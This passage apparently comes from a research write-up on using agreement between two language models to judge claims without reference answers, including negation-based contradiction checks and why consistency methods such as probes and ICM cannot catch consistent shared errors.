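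In Gorbett and colleagues' tests, agreement between two models was most reliable on simple statements that models rarely get wrong, such as "61 is smaller than 72". Typically, less than 3% of the simple statements that both models accepted were false, compared with between 8% and 37% on three harder datasets, which covered inferences from text, yes-or-no questions about passages, and film reviews. Correlated errors matter less when models are accurate, because two models can't both accept a false claim more often than the better one does.

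Gorbett and colleagues also detected some shared errors without reference answers by asking each model about a claim and its opposite, exactly one of which was true. If both models accepted "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72", they shared at least one error. On the harder datasets, such contradictions proved that at least 2–11% of jointly accepted claims were false.

The check can't detect consistent errors. If both models accept that 61 is larger than 72 and reject the opposite, their answers are as consistent as correct answers would be. Training the probes on both versions of each claim reduced their contradictions but left many consistent errors. ICM's consistency repairs carry a similar risk because they can remove a contradiction by keeping the false label and changing the true one.
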